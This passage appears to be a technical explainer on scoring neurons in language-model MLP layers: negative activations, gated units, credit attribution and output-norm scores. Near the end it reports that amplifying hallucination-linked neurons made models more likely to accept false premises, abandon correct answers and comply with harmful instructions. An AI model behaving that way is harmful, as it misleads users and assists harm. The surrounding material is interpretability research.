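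The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, which all have gated layers with SiLU. In every layer, the researchers took the 1% of neurons whose gate pre-activations had the largest distance and set their negative pre-activations to zero just before the SiLU, replacing $z$ with $\max(z, 0)$.

The first control clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons, over ten trials. The second clamped the neurons with the smallest distances, using enough of them to raise perplexity by the same amount. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Matching the effect of 1% of the Wasserstein neurons took about 20% of the other neurons in Qwen, 35–40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

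Two benchmarks, BLiMP and TSE, measured grammar. Both consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of grammatical phenomena, and TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering three of them, including subject-verb agreement.

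| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | 1% Wasserstein neurons clamped | Perplexity-matched control | 1% random neurons clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

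Clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduced Llama's and Mistral's TSE scores almost to chance, while the control with the same perplexity slightly improved them. In each model, the control did more damage on seven of eight other benchmarks, which cover science questions, common sense and similar abilities. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama lost 4.9 points from clamping the Wasserstein neurons and 20.7 from the control.

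The evidence for a specific link to grammar is weaker in Qwen. Each of the two interventions had the larger effect on four of the eight benchmarks, and clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered the score by 5.4 points on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, compared with 6.2 on TSE. For judging a magnitude score, the large effect of the negative values matters more than the link to grammar.

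Negative activations can help distinguish tokens, as one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, illustrates. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens with similar input vectors that this neuron separated most strongly, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was more negative than the other. GELU maps a moderately negative value to about −0.17 and a very negative one to nearly zero, so the outputs still differ. ReLU would have returned zero for both, and a score that counts only positive activations would treat the neuron as inactive on both tokens.

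Early layers rely most on differences between negative values. Clamping negative values in only the first four layers of Llama raised the error by 20% on negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that need a suitable context. Clamping also did more harm in layers whose neurons separated more pairs by such differences. Kong and colleagues call this correlation only suggestive, because clamping negative values necessarily erases differences between two negative values more than any others.

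### Flipping the sign and keeping the size

Clamping changes both the sign and the size of an activation, so it can't show which of them mattered. An appendix to the same paper separates the two by comparing four changes to the SiLU of the top Wasserstein neurons.

| Change | Output when $z > 0$ | Output when $z < 0$ | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the negative side | $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ | 0 | Large increase |
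| Straighten the positive side | $z$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ | Very little |
| Zero the positive side | 0 | $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ | Larger increase than zeroing the negative side |
| Flip the negative side | $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ | $-\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ | From 6.50 to 2,277 with 2% of neurons |

The appendix does not name the model used for these results. Since the activation function is SiLU, the model should be one of the three gated models, not Pythia.

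The flip directly tests magnitude scores. For the same layer input, each neuron has the same absolute activation and the same output weights before and after the change, so any score built from those two quantities rates the neurons identically in both versions. Yet one version predicts text well, with an average loss of 1.9 per token, while the other has an average loss of 7.7 and a perplexity 350 times as high. The model therefore depends on the sign of the activations, which these scores discard.

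Kong and colleagues also conclude that inverting the sign does more harm than removing the activation. Inverting the sign does raise perplexity more, but it is also a larger change. Replacing a contribution $v$ with zero moves the layer's output by $\|v\|$, while replacing it with $-v$ moves it by $2\|v\|$, so some of the extra damage may come from the size of the change. Tripling the negative activations would be a useful third condition because it would move each contribution as far as the flip does while keeping its sign.

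Zeroing the positive side of the same neurons, however, did more damage than zeroing the negative side, which Kong and colleagues take as a sign that positive activations carry most of the information. Most neurons are also far less sensitive, as clamping a random 1% of them lowered scores by at most 0.3 points on either grammar benchmark in any model. Ignoring negative activations therefore loses little for a typical neuron taken alone. The matched control is a reason not to ignore them across a whole layer, since clamping them in 20–50% of ordinary neurons raised perplexity as much as clamping them in the special 1%.

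### What to inspect in a new model

The configuration file or the code normally names the activation function, but "GELU" can mean the exact function or an approximation, so the version is worth checking. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, lists $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$ as a common approximation. This is Swish with $\beta = 1.702$, and its lowest value is −0.164. At $z = -2$, it returns −0.064, which is about 40% larger in magnitude than exact GELU's −0.046, and many pre-activations may lie in this region. Anyone who recomputes activations outside the model should use the version the model was trained with.

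If the function is ReLU and the layer has no gate, there are no negative activations, and the remaining danger is cancellation through the output weights. Otherwise, the next step is to record each neuron's positive and negative activations separately on representative text, because the maximum and the mean can both hide the negative ones. For example, suppose a GELU neuron has a pre-activation of −0.75 on 95% of tokens and 3 on the rest. Its maximum activation is 3.0 and its minimum is −0.17, so it looks like an ordinary neuron that occasionally fires. But negative activations make up 52% of its total absolute activation, and its mean is −0.01 because the positive and negative activations almost cancel.

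If the negative values hardly vary, as in this example, the neuron adds nearly the same vector on most tokens, so it does little to distinguish them. A wide spread may mean that the neuron is separating inputs in the way Kong and colleagues describe.

A sign-flip test then shows whether the negative activations matter to the model's behaviour. It takes a few lines of code to replace every negative activation in a chosen set of neurons with its absolute value and measure the loss. In a gated layer, the replacement applies to the gate value before it is multiplied by the up value. Making the same change to an equal number of random neurons provides a baseline. The chosen set should include neurons with both low and high magnitude scores, because the low-ranked ones are the candidates for deletion. If the loss barely changes, the sign of the negative activations matters little for those neurons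 on that text, but if it rises sharply, the score needs to keep the sign.

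## Checking gated units such as SwiGLU

The up value can have either sign, so a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as strongly as it can add it. The sign of the gate alone therefore does not determine whether the neuron adds or subtracts that vector.

### Four sign combinations

The gate is open when its input is positive and closed otherwise. A closed gate still lets some signal through when its input is negative, because SiLU then returns a small negative number. Combining the two signs gives four cases.

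| Gate input | Up value | Activation | Largest possible size with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | No limit |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | No limit |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | 0.28 times the up value |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 0.28 times the size of the up value |

Two neurons can reach nearly the same activation in different ways:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
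|---|---|---|
| Gate input | −1 | 2 |
| Gate value | −0.27 | 1.76 |
| Up value | −2 | 0.3 |
| Activation | +0.54 | +0.53 |
| Activation if the gate input rises by 1 | 0 | +0.86 |
| Activation if the up value falls by 1 | +0.81 | −1.23 |

If A and B have output vectors of the same length, a magnitude score ranks them equally, which is correct for this input. But the same change in the stream can bring one unit's output close to zero and strengthen the other's, or strengthen one and flip the sign of the other, so a score from a few inputs may not hold for new ones.

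In a gated layer, "activation size" can also mean the size of the gate value, the up value, or their product, and published scores differ in which they use. Only the product scales the vector that the neuron writes. Ranking by the gate value puts B far ahead, ranking by the up value puts A far ahead, and ranking by the product makes them equal.

The sign of the product also means nothing by itself. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. For example, neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B has a largest activation of +5.12 in their 2025 paper and −5.12 in their 2026 tool, because the two orient its weights in opposite ways. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because the two reversals cancel.

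### Classifying neurons by their weights

Because sign and size leave so much undetermined, Gerstner and Schütze compared what each neuron reads with what it writes. They computed the cosine similarity of the output vector $d_k$ with the up vector $u_k$ and with the gate vector $g_k$, and treated a similarity as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeded 0.5. The sign of $\cos(g_k, d_k)$ does not matter, because reversing both $u_k$ and $d_k$ flips it without changing the neuron's output. This leaves six classes of neuron. The descriptions below assume an open gate, and a closed gate reverses the write.

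| Class | $\cos(u_k, d_k)$ | $\cos(g_k, d_k)$ | What the neuron does | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | Adds more of a direction that both vectors read | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | Strengthens what the up vector reads, if the gate's separate condition holds | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | Removes a direction that both vectors read | 847 |
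| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | Weakens what the up vector reads, if the gate's condition holds | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the up value | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | Writes in a direction that neither vector reads | 192,377 |

The counts include "atypical" neurons, whose gate and up vectors are related differently than in the textbook case. Orthogonal-output neurons make up 55% of the total and conditional-enrichment neurons 35%.

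All 12 models in the study, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, had the same broad pattern: conditional enrichment was common in the early-middle layers, and the median of $\cos(u_k, d_k)$ was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they also read, as did half of those in layers 7 to 11. Findings from older models may not transfer, since earlier work on GPT-2, which has plain GELU layers, found what Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

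An enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron can have the same magnitude score even though one reinforces a direction in the residual stream and the other removes it. The classes distinguish the two using only the weights, and computing them takes less than a minute per model. But they do not measure importance, and Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments for later work. The 0.5 threshold is permissive, and the outputs of even the orthogonal-output neurons tend to point partly towards a direction they read.

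Weights can also poorly predict which signs occur in practice. In most neurons the gate and up vectors are nearly orthogonal, but they can still respond to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking". If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up vector is (0, 1), an input of (1, 1) activates the neuron strongly, and only inputs with two positive coordinates produce a positive activation through an open gate. If both vectors were (1, 0), any input with a positive first coordinate would do so. The extra precision may explain why the conditional classes are much larger than the unconditional ones.

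### A neuron that promotes and suppresses the same word

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data to see what a neuron does under each of the four combinations. For every neuron, it recorded how often each combination occurred and the 16 strongest examples of each.

The main example is the neuron with the largest activation of ±5.12, which is in the final layer. In GLUScope's orientation, its output vector corresponds to "again", and its gate and up vectors both correspond to the opposite of "again". In 67.7% of activations, the gate was open but the up value was negative, even though the gate and up vectors are similar and their signs should usually match. The activation is then negative, so the neuron subtracts "again". In the strongest cases, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", and the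 neuron may be keeping a similar word from competing with it.

In the 17.3% of cases where both factors were negative, the neuron adds "again". The strongest examples came where "again" was correct or plausible, such as after "once". Activations in these cases never exceeded 1.58. Gerstner and Schütze found no interpretable pattern in the other two sign combinations.

A list of this neuron's largest positive and negative activations would miss the cases where it promotes "again", because stronger activations from other combinations fill both ends of the list. Even an activation of 1.58 requires an up value of at least 5.7 in magnitude when the gate has a value that many scores treat as inactive.

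This evidence comes from one neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze chose partly because it was easy to interpret. It is still a reason to keep the strongest examples for each sign combination, which requires no extra runs of the model.

### Finding language neurons

Research on neurons that respond to particular languages gives larger-scale evidence. The common score, LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how often a neuron's gate value is positive in each language, scales these rates to sum to one, and takes their entropy. A low score marks a neuron as language-specific because entropy is low when one language dominates.

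Suppose a study covers seven languages, so the maximum entropy is 1.95. A neuron whose gate is open on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.75. A neuron whose gate is open on 10% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.87. The second neuron also distinguishes one language from the rest, but LAPE scores it as nearly unspecific because its gate is usually closed for that language.

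*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the count with the whole distribution of gate values. For each neuron, the method estimates a distribution per language and measures how much each pair of distributions overlaps, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible, and assigns the neuron to the languages in the smaller group. The main experiments keep the 1% of neurons with the least overlap.

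The researchers selected neurons using 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages. They then replaced each neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages and measured how much the loss rose on separate text. On Wikipedia, replacing the new method's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B raised the target language's loss 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing LAPE's. On FLORES+, a translation benchmark, it raised the loss 5.4 times as much. The new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons, and LAPE selected 4,587. Replacing the new method's set also lowered accuracy in the target language more, by 4.9 points compared with 2.8 on a reading test and by 9.4 compared with 7.0 on school mathematics.

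The difference is clearest for English. LAPE identified 61 English neurons, and replacing their values raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 0.004 per token. The distribution-aware method identified 188, and replacing their values raised the loss by 1.47 per token, which more than quadrupled perplexity. Across three models, 63–72% of the English neurons identified by the distribution-aware method had a negative average gate value on English text.

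The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting the same 188 neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011. These gate values are already close to zero on English text, so zeroing them changes little, whereas the average from other languages is much higher. With zeroing, the method's advantage over LAPE falls from 4.9-fold to about 2.4-fold. Replacing the values with the other-language average therefore shows mainly that loss on English text rises when these gates open as they do in other languages.

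A larger shift could raise the loss more in any neuron, so the researchers also shifted randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013, compared with an average of 1.20 for the selected neurons.

Steering the output gave further evidence that the negative neurons have a separate function. The researchers changed neurons for the source and target languages together and checked which language the model then produced. For English, they used either the neurons with positive averages on English text or those with negative averages. Switching from English to another language succeeded 75% of the time with the negative group, 15% with the positive group and 1% with LAPE's neurons. Switching into English succeeded 71% of the time with the negative group, 96% with the positive group and 97% with LAPE's neurons. When the two English groups were matched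 in size, the negative group's success rate for switching out of English was 76%.

LAPE's neurons had a larger total effect on Chinese and Japanese than the distribution-aware method's. The distribution-aware method assigned only 27 neurons to Chinese alone, and replacing them had almost no effect. It placed most of the Chinese neurons in groups shared with other languages. Replacing the 232 neurons it assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the Chinese loss by 1.24.

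All of these selections used the gate value, but only the product reaches the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gate value was positive 16% to 48% of the time, depending on the layer. The fraction of products that were positive was within 0.002 of 0.5 in every layer of that model and in all 36 layers of SmolLM3 3B.

Individual neurons can still be mostly positive or mostly negative despite this even split. The "again" neuron, for example, is negative at least two thirds of the time. Reversing both the up and output vectors leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so training should not favour either orientation. Mostly positive neurons should therefore be about as common as mostly negative ones, and a layer's average should be one half even if every neuron is lopsided.

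Counting positive products still works badly. Selectivity here is the damage to the target languages divided by the damage to the others. Selecting neurons by the product, while still changing the gate value, lowered LAPE's selectivity on Wikipedia from 22.8 to 4.5 and the distribution-aware method's from 273.7 to 193.9. Zero is a natural threshold for a gate because it separates open from closed, but the product has no such threshold.

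### Dividing the credit for a product

A method can rank whole neurons without deciding how much of each activation is due to the gate and how much to the up value. It has to decide when it traces credit further back. One attention head may have opened the gate while another supplied the up value, and each head's share depends on how the method splits credit for the product between the two factors.

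In a gated unit, the gate input $s$ gives the gate value $a = \phi(s)$, which is multiplied by the up value $v$. Gradient times input, the usual starting point for attribution, counts this product twice. The derivative of $av$ with respect to $a$ is $v$, so $a$ receives credit $av$. By the same calculation, $v$ also receives $av$, and the two credits add up to $2av$. The error doubles with each such product, so credit that passes through three of them is eight times too large.

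Tracing the gate's credit back to $s$ brings in the slope of SiLU, so the total is no longer exactly double the output. For neuron B, the gate's term is 0.65 and the up value's is 0.53, which sum to 1.18 for an output of 0.53. For neuron A, the terms are 0.14 and 0.54, respectively. With a gate input of −3 and an up value of −2, the output is +0.28, but the gate's term is −0.53 and the total is −0.24. The total has the wrong sign because SiLU slopes downward at −3.

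Researchers faced the same choice with LSTMs, recurrent networks in which gates multiply signals. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes several rules for dividing the relevance of such a product between its factors. The table shows the results of three of these rules for neurons A and B, alongside gradient times input and the effect of removal.

| Rule | A: gate | A: up value | B: gate | B: up value |
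|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Gate held fixed | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Equal split | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Split in proportion to the two values | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Drop in output when the factor is set to zero | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

**Holding the gate fixed** gives all the credit to the up value. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that this is the same as computing gradient times input with the gate value treated as a constant, which takes one line of code. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies the rule on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. This argument is weaker for SwiGLU. An LSTM gate normally lies between 0 and 1, while a SwiGLU gate value has no upper limit and can be negative,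 which flips the sign of the up value.

This rule assigns no credit through the gate. If an attention head raises neuron B's gate input from 0 to 2, the head gets no credit for that change, even though the neuron's entire output depends on the head.

**Splitting equally**, often called the half rule, keeps the total correct. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) implements it by replacing the product $p$ with $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Freeze}(p)$, where the frozen half counts as a constant. The output stays the same and the gradient is halved. *RelP* (2025) adapts relevance propagation to the internal components of language models. It applied the rule only to Qwen2 and Gemma 2 because the GPT-2 and Pythia models it also tested have no gates.

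Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the half rule to score individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and find those that make a verb agree with its subject. Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Their method outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. It also froze the normalization divisors, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside SiLU, so the result does not show how much the half rule itself contributed.

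When credit is split equally at each multiplication, each factor's share depends on how the factors are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computing (2 × 3) × 4 assigns credits of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) assigns 12, 6 and 6. Setting any factor to zero removes all 24. The same problem applies to mixture-of-experts models, where the router's weight is a third factor. If the code multiplies the gate and up values first, the router gets half the credit and the other two get a quarter each. A different order would change these shares without changing the model.

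**Splitting in proportion** makes the shares depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Making B's up vector ten times longer and its output vector ten times shorter leaves its write unchanged, but raises the up value's share from 15% to 63%. The shares also become extreme when the two values nearly cancel in the denominator $a + v$. With a gate value of −0.27 and an up value of 0.30, the shares are about −9 and +10. Using absolute values in the ratio prevents extreme shares, but they still depend on scale.

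### Dual Path Attribution

A fourth approach traces the two factors separately and lets the analyst weight them. *Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, distinguishes a content pathway through the up value from a control pathway through the gate. A later version of the paper calls the method Layer-wise Target Propagation. The method carries the output token's vector backwards through the network and scores each component by the dot product of its write with the resulting vector.

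Suppose that the vector arriving at a neuron is $t$, and let $\lambda = d_k \cdot t$. Leaving out the frozen normalization scale, the neuron passes back

$$t_{\text{content}} = \lambda\, a\, u_k, \qquad t_{\text{control}} = \lambda\, \frac{a}{s}\, v\, g_k.$$

The first formula holds the gate fixed. The second holds the up value fixed and replaces SiLU with a straight line from the origin through its current value, which has slope $a/s$. The dot product of either vector with the neuron's input is $\lambda a v$, the neuron's full contribution, so the total stays correct as long as the weights on the two vectors add to 1. By default, each weight is one half. At a gated layer, this is the rule Arora and colleagues used, since $a/s$ is the sigmoid they froze.

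The straight line is accurate for the effect of setting the gate input to zero but can be wrong for small changes. At neuron A's gate input of −1, the line's slope is 0.27, while SiLU's is 0.07. At −3, the line slopes upward while SiLU slopes downward, so a component that slightly raises the gate input can receive credit of the wrong sign.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the method by ranking attention heads and MLP neurons, then removing either the top-ranked components or everything except them. The score is the area under the curve for keeping the top components minus the area for removing them, so higher is better. The tasks were Known 1000, a set of factual statements to complete, and indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must supply the right person's name. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

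| Ranking method | Known 1000 | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| MLP neurons by activation size | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Components by norm | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Attribution patching, a gradient estimate of ablation | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention heads by activation size | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Dual Path Attribution | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Scores can exceed 100 because leaving out components that oppose the correct token can raise its probability above the original. Dual Path Attribution scored highest on factual statements by a wide margin, but on IOI it scored lower than ranking attention heads by size. Ranking by size also scored higher on IOI in Qwen3 4B, but lower in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B.

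When MLP neurons were ranked by activation size, removing the top neurons nearly eliminated the correct prediction, but keeping only those neurons recovered it no better than chance. Large activations therefore identified neurons that were necessary for the prediction but not sufficient for it. The recovery test may be unfair to this ranking, however, because the ranking includes no attention heads, which the model needs to move information between tokens.

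Jantsch and colleagues compared the credit rules directly by varying how they split credit between the gate and the up value in Llama 3.1 8B, while leaving the treatment of attention unchanged. They did this for IOI components and for words in IMDb film reviews.

| Share of credit given to the up value | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% (gate held fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, IOI | 144.4 | 148.6 | 87.7 | 45.0 |
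| Input words, IMDb reviews | 32.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 26.2 |

Holding the gate fixed gave the worst result on both tasks. For IOI components, the best score was 153.4, with only a 10% share for the up value. The equal split was close to the best for input words but far from it for components. These results come from one model, but they are a reason not to hold the gate fixed by default. Anyone who tunes the weights should use different data from the final test.

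Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching, a form of ablation, for all 1,024 attention heads on 200 IOI prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. They did not report the same check for MLP neurons, where the gate rule applies most directly. Their method's advantage is speed, as it took 129 seconds on a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with about 90 minutes for patching.

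Its approximations also omit interactions between the two factors. Suppose one earlier component supplies half of neuron B's gate input and half of its up value. The equal split credits the component with half the output, or 0.26. Removing it leaves a gate input of 1 and an up value of 0.15, so the output falls from 0.53 to 0.11, a drop of 0.42. Any rule whose credits add up to the output will understate the effect of some removals, because each factor is necessary for the whole product. An engineer should therefore use these credits to choose candidates for deletion, then measure the effect of removing them together.

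## Scoring neurons by the size of their output

An engineer who only needs to rank whole neurons can use the output norm, the length of the vector that each neuron writes. If $h_k$ is neuron $k$'s activation (the gate value times the up value in a gated layer), the neuron writes $n_k = h_k d_k$, and its output norm is

$$\|n_k\| = |h_k|\,\|d_k\|.$$

The output norm, unlike activation size, doesn't depend on how a neuron's scale is split between its up and output vectors, but it still discards direction. Whether that matters depends on how the score is used. Engineers first adopted it to save computation, and researchers later used it to look for the neurons behind a behaviour.

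### Skipping neurons with small outputs

In a ReLU network, software can skip every neuron whose activation is zero without changing the result. SiLU and GELU almost never return exactly zero, so Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, treated a neuron as inactive when its output norm fell below a threshold $\varepsilon$. In every layer of LLaMA-2 7B, most output norms were small and a few were large. To measure the damage from skipping the small ones, they defined the cumulative errors of tail truncation (CETT):

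$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\left\|\sum_{k \in D} n_k\right\|}{\|m\|}, \qquad D = \{k : \|n_k\| < \varepsilon\},$$

where $m$ is the layer's full output. Output norms grow with depth, so one threshold would not suit every layer. Zhang and colleagues instead set a maximum CETT and searched for the largest threshold that kept the error below it.

Dropping about 70% of LLaMA-2 7B's neurons at each token gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered the average benchmark score by about 1%. Dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. In each of four 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with different activation functions, performance was fairly stable up to a CETT of 0.2 and then fell. The dropped set changes from token to token, so these results don't mean that an engineer could permanently delete 70% of the neurons.

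CETT's numerator is the norm of the sum of the dropped neurons' outputs, so it already accounts for cancellation among them. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose outputs lie along one line and sum to 10 − 6 + 3 − 2 = 5.

| Neuron | Output | Output norm divided by the layer's | Signed share | CETT after dropping this neuron and all smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
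| B | −6 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | +3 | 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | −2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Dropping C and D together does less damage than dropping D alone, because they partly cancel. This cancellation can be very large in a real layer. LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so dropping 70% of them removes about 7,700. If the dropped neurons' outputs were equal in size and unrelated in direction, a CETT of 0.2 would mean that their sizes added up to nearly 18 times the size of the layer's output.

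The example also shows that CETT can fall as the threshold rises. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as always increasing and relies on this to find thresholds by binary search. With thousands of neurons, adding one more rarely changes the sum much, so the search should usually work, but it's worth checking the CETT at the threshold it returns.

Luo and colleagues argue mainly against measuring sparsity by counting zeros. That method doesn't work for SiLU, and dropping every activation below a small positive threshold also drops the negative ones, some of which are not negligible. Taking absolute values fixes this, but a single threshold for all layers is hard to choose. They compared CETT with two alternatives that use the absolute gate value, one keeping a fixed number of neurons in each layer and the other applying one threshold to the whole model. At the same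 sparsity, CETT always gave the lowest perplexity. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because CETT includes the up value and the output vector and also lets the number of active neurons vary by layer.

They then raised the CETT limit until perplexity on validation text was 1% higher. Across models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, this lowered average scores by only 0.16 points on common-sense tasks and 0.30 on reading comprehension. Allowing a 10% rise in perplexity lowered reading comprehension by 3.64 points. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the 1% rule left 61% fewer active neurons than excluding only those with zero output, so many nonzero outputs were also dispensable. With more training data, ReLU models became sparser and SiLU models less sparse, which is a reason to recompute the thresholds for each checkpoint.

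### Scoring one neuron at a time

Later work turned CETT into a score for individual neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, divide each neuron's output norm at token $t$ by the norm of the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{k,t} = \frac{\|n_{k,t}\|}{\|m_t\|}.$$

They describe this as the fraction of the information flow attributable to the neuron. But the scores in a layer need not add up to 1. Their sum is the reciprocal of the cancellation ratio, $1/\kappa$, which is 4.2 in the example above.

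A neuron's score can therefore change even when its own output does not. If B's output went from −6 to −8, the layer's output would fall from 5 to 3 and A's score would rise from 2.0 to 3.3. The score also has no sign, so a gated neuron that writes +2 along its output vector on true answers and −2 on false ones gets the same score on both if the layer's output norm is the same.

Some researchers leave out the division. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) averages the plain output norm over examples and ranks neurons from all layers in a single list. Because output norms grew with depth in LLaMA-2 7B, this ranking may favour late layers regardless of the behaviour being studied. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, scores neurons by their activation-weighted contribution to the residual stream. In four task domains, most neurons scored near zero and a small fraction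 scored much higher.

There is some evidence that the output norm is better than activation size for deciding which units to delete. In *HydraLLM*, Kemme, Haberer and colleagues (2026) converted Gemma 3 270M into a model that can run at a quarter, half or three-quarters of its width. The narrower versions keep the first units in each layer, so the researchers first moved the most important units to the front. They used perplexity to compare several importance rankings before and after 20,000 steps of further training.

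| Ranking | Quarter width: before, after | Half width: before, after | Three-quarters width: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 168.6 million, 123.9 | 1.1 million, 77.4 | 41,300, 56.7 |
| Activation size | 8.45 million, 110.1 | 378,900, 71.9 | 1,540, 54.4 |
| Per-unit CETT for heads and neurons | 37,200, 106.6 | 2,430, 71.6 | 1,220, 54.4 |
| Variance times outgoing weights | 38.0 million, 118.1 | 4.87 million, 71.7 | 60.4 million, 55.0 |

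Before training, CETT beat activation size at every width. One likely reason is that the activation score uses the absolute output of the gate projection, so −5 counts as much as +5, although GELU turns −5 into almost zero. CETT's best perplexity was still 25 times the full model's 49.0, and after training CETT was barely ahead of activation size. The calibration and test text both came from Shakespeare's plays, which may favour rankings that fit that text. The experiment compared only unsigned scores, so it can't show whether a signed score would do better.

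### Finding neurons that predict hallucination

Gao and colleagues used per-neuron CETT to look for neurons associated with hallucination, in which a model gives a false answer as if it were true. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions from the TriviaQA dataset, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they averaged its CETT score over the tokens that stated the answer and, separately, over the other tokens.

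The researchers then trained a linear classifier to separate the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, using an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". A positive weight means that the neuron's output tends to be larger when the answer is false, but not that the output pushes the model towards a false answer.

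The resulting sets contained only 0.01 to 0.35 neurons per thousand, and the set for Llama 3.1 8B had about nine neurons. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of classifiers trained on equal numbers of random neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last test uses questions about things that do not exist.

| Model | TriviaQA: random, H-Neurons | BioASQ: random, H-Neurons | Nonexistent things: random, H-Neurons |
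|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 61.7, 78.4 | 59.4, 75.5 | 80.9, 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61.1, 81.0 | 52.8, 69.5 | 57.4, 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0, 76.9 | 56.0, 71.0 | 56.9, 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2, 83.6 | 61.8, 72.0 | 58.2, 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1, 70.1 | 52.9, 66.0 | 50.6, 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4, 82.7 | 66.9, 74.3 | 69.6, 96.7 |

H-Neurons did better in every comparison except Llama 3.1 8B on nonexistent things. Random neurons also beat guessing on TriviaQA, which suggests that information about hallucination is spread widely through the network.

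Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They expected larger factors to increase "over-compliance", the tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Four benchmarks measured whether the model accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when challenged, and complied with harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model.

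They also argue that scaling a neuron's activation scales its "functional importance" in proportion. Their derivation shows only that the neuron's CETT score scales approximately in proportion, because one neuron barely affects the layer's total. It doesn't show the direction of the effect or how the effects of several scaled neurons combine.

### Prediction, effect and location

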